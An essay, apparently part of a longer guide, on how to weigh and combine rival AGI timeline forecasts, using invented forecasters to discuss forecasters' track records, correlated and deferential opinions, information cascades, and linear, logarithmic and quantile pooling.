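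The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, and its choices affected the grade. It averaged within categories of prediction first and got 58 to 66%, which is lower than the mean of 75% or median of 84% it would have got by using single predictions. The team also acknowledged an error in a graph published with the scenario. The length of coding task that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the corrected curve but only 0.66 times the pace of the published one. When Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts, he relies on the team's own figure of 70 to 90%, so his assessment is not independent of theirs.

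In November the forecast was wrong in the other direction, this time too slow. After METR reported on Anthropic's progress, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. That put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by then.

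Data from other companies suggest nearly the opposite. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. The measure was the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, based on how long a person would need. Extrapolating from benchmarks gives lengths 33 times what OpenAI sees and 41 times what Google sees. The original *AI 2027* scenario gives lengths 111 and 114 times as long. Naam used little or no data from Anthropic, which may be ahead of the others, and some of the tasks that employees give to AI may be impossible. But a hundredfold gap is hard to explain entirely by these limitations.

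Ana therefore can't give *AI 2027* a single grade. Its forecasts were good on revenue, fairly good on benchmarks and, on Naam's figures, poor on the messy work people do inside companies. A long-timeline forecaster who expected AI to do better on tests than in offices could claim some credit for anticipating that last result.

### Early dates that failed

People have forecast imminent AGI before and been wrong. The best-known case against trusting such a forecaster is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to develop and popularize the argument that AI could kill everyone, and by 2022 he thought this virtually certain. Garfinkel urged readers to give Yudkowsky's estimates no more weight than those of any other smart person who had thought about AI for a long time.

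Garfinkel's clearest evidence was two failed predictions. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and he expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001, he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Garfinkel also cited Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement making the decisive discovery with little computing power. Hanson emphasized computing power and data more, and later progress has depended on huge amounts of both.

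Yudkowsky's confidence hurt his track record more than the dates he predicted did. Suppose that in 2001 one forecaster gave AGI a 70% chance of arriving by 2010 and a rival gave it 2%. The first forecaster therefore gave a 30% chance to what actually happened, no AGI by 2010, and the rival gave it 98%. That is a ratio of about 3 to 1 in the rival's favor. If the first forecaster had said 95% for the same date, the ratio would have been about 20 to 1.

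Ana can't run this calculation on Garfinkel's list, because Garfinkel openly picked the examples to illustrate a bias and expected a fuller survey to show a better record for Yudkowsky. If a forecaster gets eighteen of twenty predictions right, a list of only the two misses will make them look unreliable. Garfinkel later conceded that the post did too little to support its advice about deference and should have explained that the examples were the ones that came to mind after reading old papers and mailing lists. Garfinkel still thought Yudkowsky's record suggested a substantial bias toward dramatic and overconfident predictions.

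One critic replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for people who develop original ideas. On this view, Yudkowsky's record is a reason to take his ideas seriously even if his probabilities are too extreme. Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually original thinker but denied that originality makes someone's probabilities more reliable. Garfinkel is right for Ana's purpose, since she needs to know how much weight to give a probability. But if she gives Yudkowsky a low weight, she can infer little from that about Kokotajlo or anyone else with short timelines who made different predictions by different methods.

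Track records of AGI forecasts are also biased by which forecasts can have failed so far. Because AGI has not arrived, every forecast whose date has passed was too early, but a forecast of 2060 can't have failed yet. Ana gives AGI a 10% chance by the end of 2027 and Ben gives it 2%. If 2027 ends without AGI, she will have given that result 90% and he 98%, so his weight will rise only from 50% to 52%. If AGI does arrive by then, her weight will rise to 83%. Years without AGI therefore reduce a cautious short-timeline forecaster's weight slowly, but they sharply reduce the weight of one who was nearly certain.

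### Whether a record on benchmarks carries over to AGI

Someone who forecasts benchmarks accurately won't necessarily be right about AGI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which 421 people predicted AI capabilities and revenue for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. For SWE-bench Verified, it was 88%, and the actual score was 80.9%. They underestimated AI's score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, by 20 points. They also expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualized revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

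Half of these people expected machines that beat human workers at every task by 2030. They tended to predict higher benchmark scores than the other half. Those with later dates were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey gives Ana no reason to favor either side, though it is a weak test of very long timelines, since 90% of participants expected such machines by 2040.

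Epoch AI points out that people can agree about benchmarks and still disagree about AGI. Lifland and Erdil differ largely over how strongly a high score indicates that AGI is near. If both would have given the same probability to the scores, the ratio of their probabilities is 1, and correct benchmark forecasts, however many there are, give no reason to weight one forecaster above the other.

Ana and Ben's disagreement has the same structure. In forecasting AGI by the end of 2029, they are fairly close on whether a superhuman AI researcher arrives in time (67% for Ana, 50% for Ben) but far apart on whether AGI then follows (75% and 10%). Suppose Ana's record on AI progress justifies giving her a weight of 74%.

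| Where the 74% weight applies | Researcher arrives in time | AGI then follows | AGI by the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (equal weights) | 58.5% | 42.5% | 25% |
| First step only | 63% | 42.5% | 27% |
| Both steps | 63% | 58% | 36% |

Her record on benchmarks is relevant mainly to the first step. Using it only there adds about two percentage points to the combined forecast, while using it for the second step too adds about eleven. She needs some evidence for the larger adjustment, such as good forecasts of how quickly AI became useful outside software.

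There are also fewer separate tests than there seem to be, because the XPT's four AI results, Todd's benchmarks and *AI 2027*'s coding measures all depend partly on the same improvement in language models. Open Philanthropy had found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament also underestimated benchmark progress, so the error is persistent, but it still concerns a single trend.

The choice of questions favors some forecasters too. Benchmarks are popular because they give clear answers, and AI tends to improve fastest on tasks with clear answers. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic growth and employment by now, and that they have been right. Someone pessimistic about AI's usefulness will therefore look better when judged on economic statistics than on benchmarks. Ana and Ben could reduce this problem by choosing the questions together before either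 knows the answers, and by asking someone else to grade the forecasts.

People also learn from their mistakes. The XPT forecasts date from 2022, and the Forecasting Research Institute found that experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations for AI by spring 2026. Todd's forecasts improved after he corrected his two errors. If Ana moves a superforecaster's current AGI date earlier because of what superforecasters said in 2022, she may be repeating a correction that person has already made.

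But she shouldn't assume that they have corrected enough. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander 2026) reports that top forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In early summer 2026, after several years of such surprises, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year.

The XPT provides one direct check on whether short-term accuracy is related to long-term views. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100. Accurate forecasters were spread across both sides, so giving them more weight would hardly have changed the group's overall view, though they might still be better judges of the distant future. The questions that resolve in 2030 will be a better test. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters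 gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

Ana can reasonably use a weight near 74% when experts and superforecasters disagree about AI's abilities over the next year or two, and one much closer to 50% when they disagree about AGI itself. She can give a rival less weight if that person was nearly certain about dates that turned out to be wrong.

### What weight AI forecasting systems deserve

Ana could also ask an AI. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was the first identified system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions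 taken from prediction markets, which often need judgment about one-off events.

One weakness of the comparison is that superforecasters last answered ForecastBench questions in 2024, so the institute has to estimate how they would do on today's. According to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, superforecasters have complained that the old human results, the many data-heavy questions and the repeated attempts allowed to AI all bias the comparison.

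Recent contests support the same conclusion, though. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier the gap had been about 20 points. The four best individual forecasters were still human. In 2025, de Neufville argued that AI couldn't compete with the best humans on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he now thinks it is close, though he works with a company that sells AI forecasts.

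On ordinary short-term questions, then, Ana can give one of the best AI systems about as much weight as a superforecaster. But many AGI forecasts depend on a condition, such as nobody slowing AI down, and Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago. The people he spoke to thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions. AI systems have also, like humans, tended to underestimate AI progress, including on the Millennium problems, so Ana should be as wary of their forecasts about AI as she is of superforecasters'.

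An AI system can build a short-term record much faster than a person. ForecastBench can give a new system a preliminary rank after about ten days, once it has answers to 225 questions. But no system has a record on questions that take ten years to resolve, and the system that answers Ana today may be obsolete long before 2039.

She also shouldn't count ten AI systems as ten superforecasters. In Wilson's contest, a team of all 274 bots did much worse than a team of the best ten. A system that searches the web before it forecasts AGI will probably find the dates that Kokotajlo, Erdil and LEAP's experts have published, so its forecast may partly copy theirs.

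## Counting independent opinions when forecasters defer to one another

People copy published forecasts too. Suppose ten of Ana's colleagues tell her they expect AGI by 2029. Their agreement gives her good reason to become more confident if each of them worked this out alone from different evidence, but if nine of them got the date from the tenth, she has only one independent opinion.

Colleagues who never talk to each other can also make the same mistake. If all ten extrapolate from the same benchmark and the benchmark is misleading, they will all be wrong in the same direction. So Ana needs to know how correlated their errors are, whatever the cause.

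### How many opinions a group is worth

Statisticians measure this with a correlation, r. It is 0 if one forecaster's error is no guide to another's, and 1 if they always make the same error. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate, their errors average zero over many questions, and every pair has the same correlation r. Their average forecast is then as reliable as the average of this many independent forecasters:

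n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

To see why, call one forecaster's average squared error v. Independent errors partly cancel, so the average of m forecasts has a squared error of v/m. Correlated errors cancel less, so the average of n forecasts has a squared error of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

With 20 forecasters and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 20/10.5, or about 1.9.

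| Forecasters | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |

If forecasters' errors have a correlation of r, the effective number of independent forecasters never exceeds 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.5, a thousand forecasters count as no more than two. Adding 980 such forecasters to a group of 20 raises the effective number only from 1.9 to 2.0, whereas adding one outsider whose errors are unrelated to the group's raises it to 2.9, if the forecasts are suitably weighted.

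Correlation between forecasters' opinions can greatly reduce how much their agreement should change someone's mind. Suppose Ben gives AGI a 5% chance by the end of 2029, and hearing one informed person predict it would double his odds. Twenty independent people would multiply his odds by about a million, and he should become almost certain. If their opinions had a correlation of 0.5, the same twenty people would multiply his odds by only about 3.7, and his probability should rise to 16%.

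Nobody can measure r for AGI forecasts yet, because there are no errors to compare. Ana has to estimate it from how the forecasters formed their views.

### How a cascade starts

In a deference cascade, people adopt a view one after another because others hold it, so many stated opinions rest on few independent judgments. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons well. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews their model and three decades of later work.

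In a simple version applied to timelines, the truth is either "short" or "long", and both are equally likely at the start. Each forecaster has private evidence that points to the right answer two times in three. They speak in turn, each saying only "short" or "long" after hearing everyone before them.

1. Fay speaks first. She has only her own evidence, which points to "short", so she says "short".
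2. Gus can tell what Fay's evidence was. If his own also points to "short", he says "short" and is 80% confident. If it points to "long", the two pieces of evidence cancel out. In this version of the model, he then goes with his own and says "long".
3. Suppose Gus said "short". Hana now knows of two pieces of evidence for "short". Even if hers points to "long", "short" is still ahead by one and has a 67% chance of being right. She says "short" whatever her evidence is.
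4. Ivo realizes that Hana would have said "short" anyway, so he learns nothing from her. He is in the position she was in, and he says "short" too. So does everyone after him.

If Gus had said "long" instead, his answer would have cancelled Fay's and Hana would have started afresh. A run therefore begins once one answer is two ahead. A pair like Fay and Gus has a 4/9 chance of both being right and a 1/9 chance of both being wrong. Otherwise they disagree and the next pair starts again. Right runs are four times as common as wrong ones, so one run in five is wrong.

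The hundredth forecaster in line is right 80% of the time, compared with 67% for someone working alone. If everyone had described their private evidence instead, the majority view of 101 people would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. A listener who hears a hundred people in a row say "short" should be only 80% confident that they are right, the same as after the first two.

The result depends on what Gus does when the evidence is tied. If he tosses a coin, he will sometimes say "short" when his own evidence points to "long", and Hana will follow him. Wrong runs then rise to two in seven. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that everyone after Gus benefits if he is slightly overconfident and always trusts his own evidence.

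Reputation makes this problem worse. If everyone knows that Fay's evidence is slightly better than theirs, Gus will follow her even when his own evidence supports a different conclusion. The whole run then depends on Fay alone and is wrong about one time in three. The judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted from most junior to most senior, which kept junior judges from following senior ones.

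Cascades are also fragile. Everyone in a cascade knows that it is based on very little evidence, so one new piece of public evidence, no better than what each person has privately, can make the next forecaster use their own evidence again. Many people can therefore change their minds at once without much new evidence.

Real forecasters can do better than the people in this model, because they can give probabilities. If Hana could say "67%" when her evidence pointed to "long" and "89%" when it pointed to "short", Ivo would know which evidence she had seen, and no information would be lost. But he could work this out only if he knew whom Hana had listened to, and Ana usually doesn't know who has read whom.

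### Whom forecasters deferred to in 2022

In October 2022, 91 users of two online forums popular with people worried about AI answered a survey about whom they deferred to most, second most and third most on AI timelines. The survey was open to anyone on the forums.

Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written an influential report on timelines. Each of these two answers was at least twice as common as any other. Kokotajlo, Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, who was then a leader of Open Philanthropy, came next, and each was named about twice as often as anyone further down. Giving more points to first choices than to third choices hardly changed the results.

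The organizers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. Someone who deferred to all three was therefore relying on fewer than three independent opinions.

The answer "myself" is also doubtful. One respondent later suspected that they had claimed an independent view when they had mostly absorbed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates. People may also not like to admit, even to themselves, that they have no view of their own. The organizers acknowledged that they had not clearly distinguished deferring to an argument from checking it oneself.

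The survey can't show how common deference was. Its 91 respondents chose to take part and may not have been typical even of the forums' users. The organizers also didn't ask respondents how much weight they gave each person.

The survey is also four years old, and the people it names have changed their views. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called such forecasts much too conservative. A new model had already reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. Anyone who took a date from Cotra in 2022 and hasn't checked it since may be defending a forecast that Cotra no longer holds.

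### Who shortened their timelines in autumn 2026

The reactions to METR's report on Anthropic are a more recent case, and easier to trace because people published their reasons. In the two weeks after the report came out on 5 November 2026, at least ten prominent people published shorter timelines or argued that the evidence now pointed to shorter timelines. Six of the ten did so in a post they wrote together, the AI Futures Project's update.

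In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

| Who | METR's estimate | Progress in mathematics | Own modelling | Other people's views or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 6 November | Main reason | | Worked out how much faster researchers must be working | Kokotajlo and Lifland commented on the draft |
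| Lifland and colleagues, 10 November | Biggest single reason | | Several extrapolations and a detailed model | Used a simple model by Davidson |
| Davidson, 12 and 18 November | Main reason | | Analyzed each stage of the feedback loop | |
| Patel, 13 November | One of several reasons | A major reason | | Debates with guests and others; an *AI 2027* author helped with the essay |

The tenth person is Christiano, whose one-in-three forecast Patel published on 16 November. Mowshowitz lists this among the prominent reactions to METR's report.

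Most of the modelling starts from METR's estimate, so it is not separate evidence that AI research has sped up. For example, Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulated futures from their existing model that matched the speed-up METR reported. The median date for a superhuman AI researcher in those futures was February 2027. Such work helps Ana see what follows from METR's estimate, but an error in that estimate would make the date wrong too.

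The same team also made forecasts that don't depend on METR's estimate in this way. Extrapolating from how much faster staff say AI makes them gave mid-2028, and extrapolating from Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does gave late 2027. But Anthropic is the company METR studied, so its figures and METR's estimate could share errors.

Progress in mathematics is more independent evidence. Anyone can check the proofs by computer, and OpenAI's system, not Anthropic's, solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Patel argues that AI's skill at well-defined problems will matter even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want new concepts and theories, while AI companies mainly want methods that work. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that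 AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. Ana can accept the proofs and still doubt the step from mathematics to AI research. An error in METR's report would not affect the proofs or that step.

Patel also cites figures from OpenAI, where the tenth of researchers who use AI coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to more than $7,000 over the summer. This is evidence from a second company, but it measures how much AI its staff use, not how much faster they make progress.

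The ten people provide about two independent updates, one from METR's report and one from mathematics, with perhaps a fraction more from the companies' own figures. The formula gives the same answer for ten forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.44. This count is a rough judgment, and it applies only to the change in their views. Kokotajlo, for example, had short timelines for years before METR's report, for his own reasons.

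The people who updated may have relied on more evidence than they cited. Mowshowitz thinks many of them should have updated months earlier, when Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing their own acceleration. METR's report may have prompted them to act on evidence they had been collecting for some time. Patel's account fits this, since Patel's views had been changing for three months. But much of that earlier evidence came from the same two companies, so it wouldn't raise the count of independent opinions much.

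Ana could also overcount by treating each post as a separate opinion. Davidson published the analysis on 12 November and a revised version on 18 November. The revision added that the conclusion took METR's report "at face value", which made the conclusion's dependence on METR clearer.

The announcements also leave out most readers of the report who didn't change their minds, because they had less reason to write about it. Erdil still gave a median of 2040 for full automation three weeks later. Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the updates but thought a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 was less likely than not, and worried that some people were overreacting.

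A few readers checked what they could themselves. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's public graph several ways, including without trend lines and with only the released models. The data fitted a jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the earlier pace. This is a separate reading of METR's data rather than new evidence, but Ana should still give it some weight because dprkay could have found that the acceleration disappeared.

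### Whether talking to each other makes people less accurate

Ana might conclude that forecasters should avoid reading each other. Experiments on simpler questions give a mixed answer.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate facts such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of 12 and answered each question five times. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for some questions, everyone's answers for others, and neither for the rest. The researchers paid them for being close to the truth, so they gained nothing by conforming.

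Seeing other people's answers brought the students' estimates much closer together but didn't significantly reduce the error of the group's combined estimate. The truth also tended to end up near the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who relied on that range would have been misled. The students nevertheless became more confident. AI forecasters who read each other every week could likewise mistake their growing agreement for progress.

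Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, suspected that seeing only other people's estimates wasn't enough to improve accuracy. They had students estimate 16 quantities, then let groups of eight to ten discuss each one online for 90 seconds and explain their reasoning. Afterwards, individual estimates were significantly more accurate on 75% of the questions. Students who worked alone and answered twice didn't improve on any.

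The two results are compatible because the researchers measured different things. A student who replaces a wild guess with the group's average becomes more accurate, but the group may not. Ana wants to learn from the whole group, so the accuracy of the combined estimate matters more to her.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, found that seeing other people's estimates can also improve a group's combined estimate, depending on who sees whose. They randomly assigned people to networks of 40. In decentralized networks, where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate after people saw their contacts' estimates. More accurate people tended to revise less, so the average moved toward them. In centralized networks, where one person was connected to everyone, the average was more likely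 to become less accurate, because it moved toward that person's estimate whether or not it was right.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. But *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian et al., 2022), a reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants, found that the effect of centralization depends on people's first guesses. When a few wild guesses distorted the average, groups did better if some people had more influence than others, because an influential person was unlikely to be one of the wild guessers. When first guesses were more evenly spread, equal influence worked better. Burton et al. (2024), in *Algorithmically mediating communication to enhance collective decision making*, still describe the effect of social influence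 on accuracy as keenly debated.

Discussion of AI timelines looks fairly centralized. In 2022 forum users named a handful of people, and in November 2026 many forecasters relied on one report. Centralization works well if the people at the center are right. But nobody has tested these findings on forecasts that take decades to resolve. People in the experiments also gave their own estimates before they saw anyone else's. Ana can do the same by writing down her forecast before she reads Ben's. She can then exchange reasons with him as well as dates.

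### Tracing an opinion to its source

When Ana hears that many people agree on a timeline, she can take these steps:

1. Ask each person for their independent impression, meaning what they would believe from their own reasoning before giving weight to other people's conclusions.
2. Follow each reason back to whoever collected the data, built the model or made the argument.
3. Check the dates. If someone held a view before a report came out, the report can't be where the view came from.
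4. Imagine that the source turned out to be wrong, and ask how far each person would move back. If someone went from 30% to 60% after METR's report and would return to 40% without it, two thirds of the change depends on METR.
5. Put people who depend on the same source in one group. Count the group as one opinion, or slightly more if some of its members tested the source in a way that could have changed their minds.
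6. Look for people who saw the same evidence and didn't move.

A group with a low count can still be right. Ten people may defer to METR because METR knows more than they do, and Ana may have good reason to defer to it too. If each of them separately checked METR's past work before deciding to trust it, their agreement is some evidence that METR is reliable. But the ten still give her little evidence about AI beyond what METR gave her.

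### Borrowed long timelines

Long-timeline forecasts need the same adjustment. LEAP's panel of more than 300 experts provides less support for its conditional median of 2050 than its size suggests, because the experts follow the same benchmarks and read much of the same news. If their errors had a correlation of only 0.1, 300 of them would count as about ten independent forecasters, and at 0.5 they would count as about two. LEAP found only small differences between professions, but this doesn't settle whether the forecasts are independent, since people in different fields could agree because they reasoned separately or because they read the same things.

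Superforecasters may also share errors. If twenty of them give late dates because they all assume the world changes slowly, Ana has only one assumption to assess.

Deference to long timelines can be harder to notice. Someone who moves their forecast to 2027 usually writes a post explaining why, so Ana can follow the links. But a person who has always expected AGI in the distant future may never have examined the question and may simply share the expectations of the people around them, so Ana should ask that person for a source too.

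Suppose Ben says that twelve economists he respects expect AGI after 2040. Eight of them cite the strong version of the computing-power bottleneck, three cite the same survey of AI researchers, and one has collected new data on how much AI speeds up laboratory work. Ben's twelve economists rely on three sources and Ana's ten forecasters rely on about two, so counting the names on each list barely helps in deciding between the two groups.

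Each list also has one source that most of its forecasters rely on. If METR overestimated the speed-up, most of the ten would have to lengthen their timelines again. If METR is right about both the speed-up and its cause, Davidson's argument rules out the strong bottleneck, and eight of Ben's twelve would simultaneously lose their main reason for long timelines.

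## Combining rival timelines into one distribution

After Ana groups her forecasters by source and chooses weights, she still has to combine their timelines into one. The usual advice, to split the difference, can mean several things. Averaging her own 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2029 with Ben's 5% gives 27.5%, while taking the geometric mean of their odds gives 19%. Averaging their median dates gives 2034, but doesn't determine her probability of AGI by the end of 2029.

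The equal weight view doesn't determine which of these rules to use. According to the philosopher Weber, its standard interpretation is the first, the arithmetic mean of the credences. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, argue that the view requires only that the answer stay the same if the two people swapped credences, a condition that many rules meet.

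### Three ways to split the difference

Let w be the weight on Ana's forecast, between 0 and 1, so that Ben's weight is 1 − w.

The linear pool is a weighted average of probabilities. If A(t) and B(t) are the probabilities that Ana and Ben give to AGI by date t, the combined probability is

w × A(t) + (1 − w) × B(t)

The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric average. For a yes-or-no question, Ana converts each probability p into odds, p / (1 − p), calculates

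(Ana's odds)^w × (Ben's odds)^(1 − w)

and converts the result back into a probability. For a whole timeline, she uses a(t) and b(t), the probability per year that each of them puts on dates around t:

a(t)^w × b(t)^(1 − w) / c

Here c is whatever number makes the total probability 1.

Quantile averaging combines dates instead of probabilities. Ana finds the date by which she gives AGI a 10% chance and the date by which Ben does, and averages the two. She repeats this for every other probability p:

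w × (Ana's date for p) + (1 − w) × (Ben's date for p)

### Two forecasts of one event

Suppose one forecaster gives a 55% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and another gives 20%, close to Kokotajlo's and Erdil's answers. With equal weights, the choice of pooling method hardly matters here. The linear pool gives 37.5%. The logarithmic pool gives about 36%, because the odds are 1.22 and 0.25 and their geometric mean is 0.55.

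The choice between linear and logarithmic pooling matters much more when a forecaster is nearly certain. For forecasts of 90% and 1%, the linear pool gives 45.5% and the logarithmic pool gives 23%. If the second forecaster moves from 1% to 0.1%, the linear pool hardly changes, but the logarithmic pool falls to 9%. A forecaster who says 0% forces the logarithmic pool to zero whatever anyone else thinks.

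Forecasters disagree about whether to average probabilities or take the geometric mean of the odds. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the plain average. If two experts give 10% and 1% and a listener doesn't know which to trust, the average is 5.5%, while the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. *My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* prefers the geometric mean for combining experts' considered views, and cites two large evaluations in which that method beat both the average and the median. But it recommends the plain average for models with mutually exclusive assumptions, such as one timeline that assumes transformative AI will come from methods like today's and another that assumes it will come from emulated beings.

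Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work out when each pooling rule gives the correct probability. Averaging is correct when exactly one of several cases applies and each forecast gives the probability in one of them. The geometric mean is correct in other situations, such as when two people report the same evidence, so their agreement adds no information.

Ana can therefore average Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities if she thinks one of them is right but doesn't know which. But Erdil's forecast already includes some chance of the software-only singularity that Kokotajlo expects, so the two forecasts are not mutually exclusive models. A cleaner method would be to ask each of them for one timeline with a singularity and one without. She could then pool their answers for each case and average the two cases, weighted by how likely she thinks a singularity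 is.

### Two whole timelines

Nora and Omar, two more invented forecasters, have median timelines of three and 14 years from now, respectively. Both timelines are lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 on the natural-log scale. Each forecaster therefore gives about a two in three chance that the wait will be between 0.37 and 2.7 times their median.

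| Timeline | Median wait (years) | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 10 years | 80% interval (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 3 | 34% | 89% | 0.8–11 |
| Omar | 14 | 3% | 37% | 3.9–50 |
| Linear pool | 6.5 | 18% | 63% | 1.3–33 |
| Logarithmic pool | 6.5 | 12% | 67% | 1.8–23 |
| Quantile average | 8.5 | 7% | 56% | 2.4–31 |
| Linear pool, 3 to 1 for Nora | 4.2 | 26% | 76% | 1.0–22 |
| Linear pool, 3 to 1 for Omar | 10.1 | 11% | 50% | 1.9–43 |

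The linear pool's median is the date at which the average of their probabilities reaches 50%. This happens at 6.5 years, when Nora gives 78% and Omar gives 22%. The logarithmic pool of these two timelines is another lognormal, whose median is the square root of 3 × 14, also 6.5 years. Quantile averaging gives a median of (3 + 14) / 2, or 8.5 years.

The two pools have the same median only because Nora and Omar are equally unsure. If Nora's standard deviation were 0.5, the linear pool's median would fall to 5.0 years and the logarithmic pool's to 4.1. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to whoever is more certain, even when the stated weights are equal. This helps if confident forecasters know more, but it also gives extra influence to forecasters who are merely overconfident.

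The last two rows show what happens if a track record justifies giving Omar three times Nora's weight. The chance of AGI within two years falls from 18% to 11%. Switching instead from the linear pool to quantile averaging lowers it to 7%, so someone who debates the weights carefully and then averages dates out of habit may have overlooked the choice with the larger effect.

*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* shows that the linear pool and the quantile average always have the same mean, but the quantile average is narrower. Here both means are 14 years. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), quantile averaging also keeps the shape the forecasts share. But its result depends on the scale. If Nora and Omar averaged the logarithms of their waiting times instead of the years, their combined median would again be 6.5 years.

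*Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023) compares the linear pool and quantile averaging as methods for combining epidemic models. Like AGI forecasters, epidemic modellers often have to combine predictions before they can test any of them. Howerton and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on why the predictions differ. They favour the linear pool when the predictions describe different possible futures, and quantile averaging when the predictions are noisy estimates of the same distribution, because averaging partly cancels the noise.

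If Nora and Omar had fitted slightly different lines to the same benchmark data, they could reasonably average their dates. But suppose Nora expects AI to speed up further AI research, and Omar expects a chip shortage to prevent this. At most one of them is right, and their disagreement gives no reason to favor dates halfway between theirs. Most disagreement about AGI timelines seems closer to the second case, so the better default is the linear pool, which averages the probabilities they assign to each date.

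*Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) gives another reason to avoid quantile averaging. The width of a quantile average doesn't depend on how far apart the experts' forecasts are. If Omar moved his whole timeline 50 years later, the quantile average would move 25 years later but get no wider.

Cooke also tested the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts answered questions from their own fields to which the researchers knew the answers. A statistical test rejected the quantile average as inaccurate in 28 studies and the equally weighted linear pool in only two. *CALQA* (2026) notes an exception in the M4 forecasting competition, where forecasters averaged the ends of their intervals and the results were mostly too wide.

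In theory, the linear pool has the opposite fault. If forecasters disagree but each is well calibrated, meaning that events they call 30% likely happen 30% of the time, the pool is too spread out. Cooke's results suggest that this rarely causes problems because experts are usually overconfident. Only 140 of the 530 experts passed the same test individually. Nobody has comparable results for AGI forecasts.

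### What survives new evidence

Suppose two years pass without AGI. Nora and Omar could each revise their timelines and then combine them, or they could revise the combination they made two years earlier. The logarithmic pool gives the same result either way, a 32% chance of AGI in the following three years. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, call this property external Bayesianity. They point out that without it, someone could influence a group by choosing whether to release information before or after the group combines its opinions.

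With the linear pool, the result depends on whether Nora and Omar revise their forecasts before or after combining them. They get 29% if they revise their old combination, and 33% if they revise separately and then average with equal weights. Nora had given AGI a 34% chance of arriving in those two years and Omar had given it 3%, so two years without AGI favor Omar's forecast over Nora's. Revising the old combination takes this into account by shifting the weights to 40% for Nora and 60% for Omar, which averaging equally at the end does not do.

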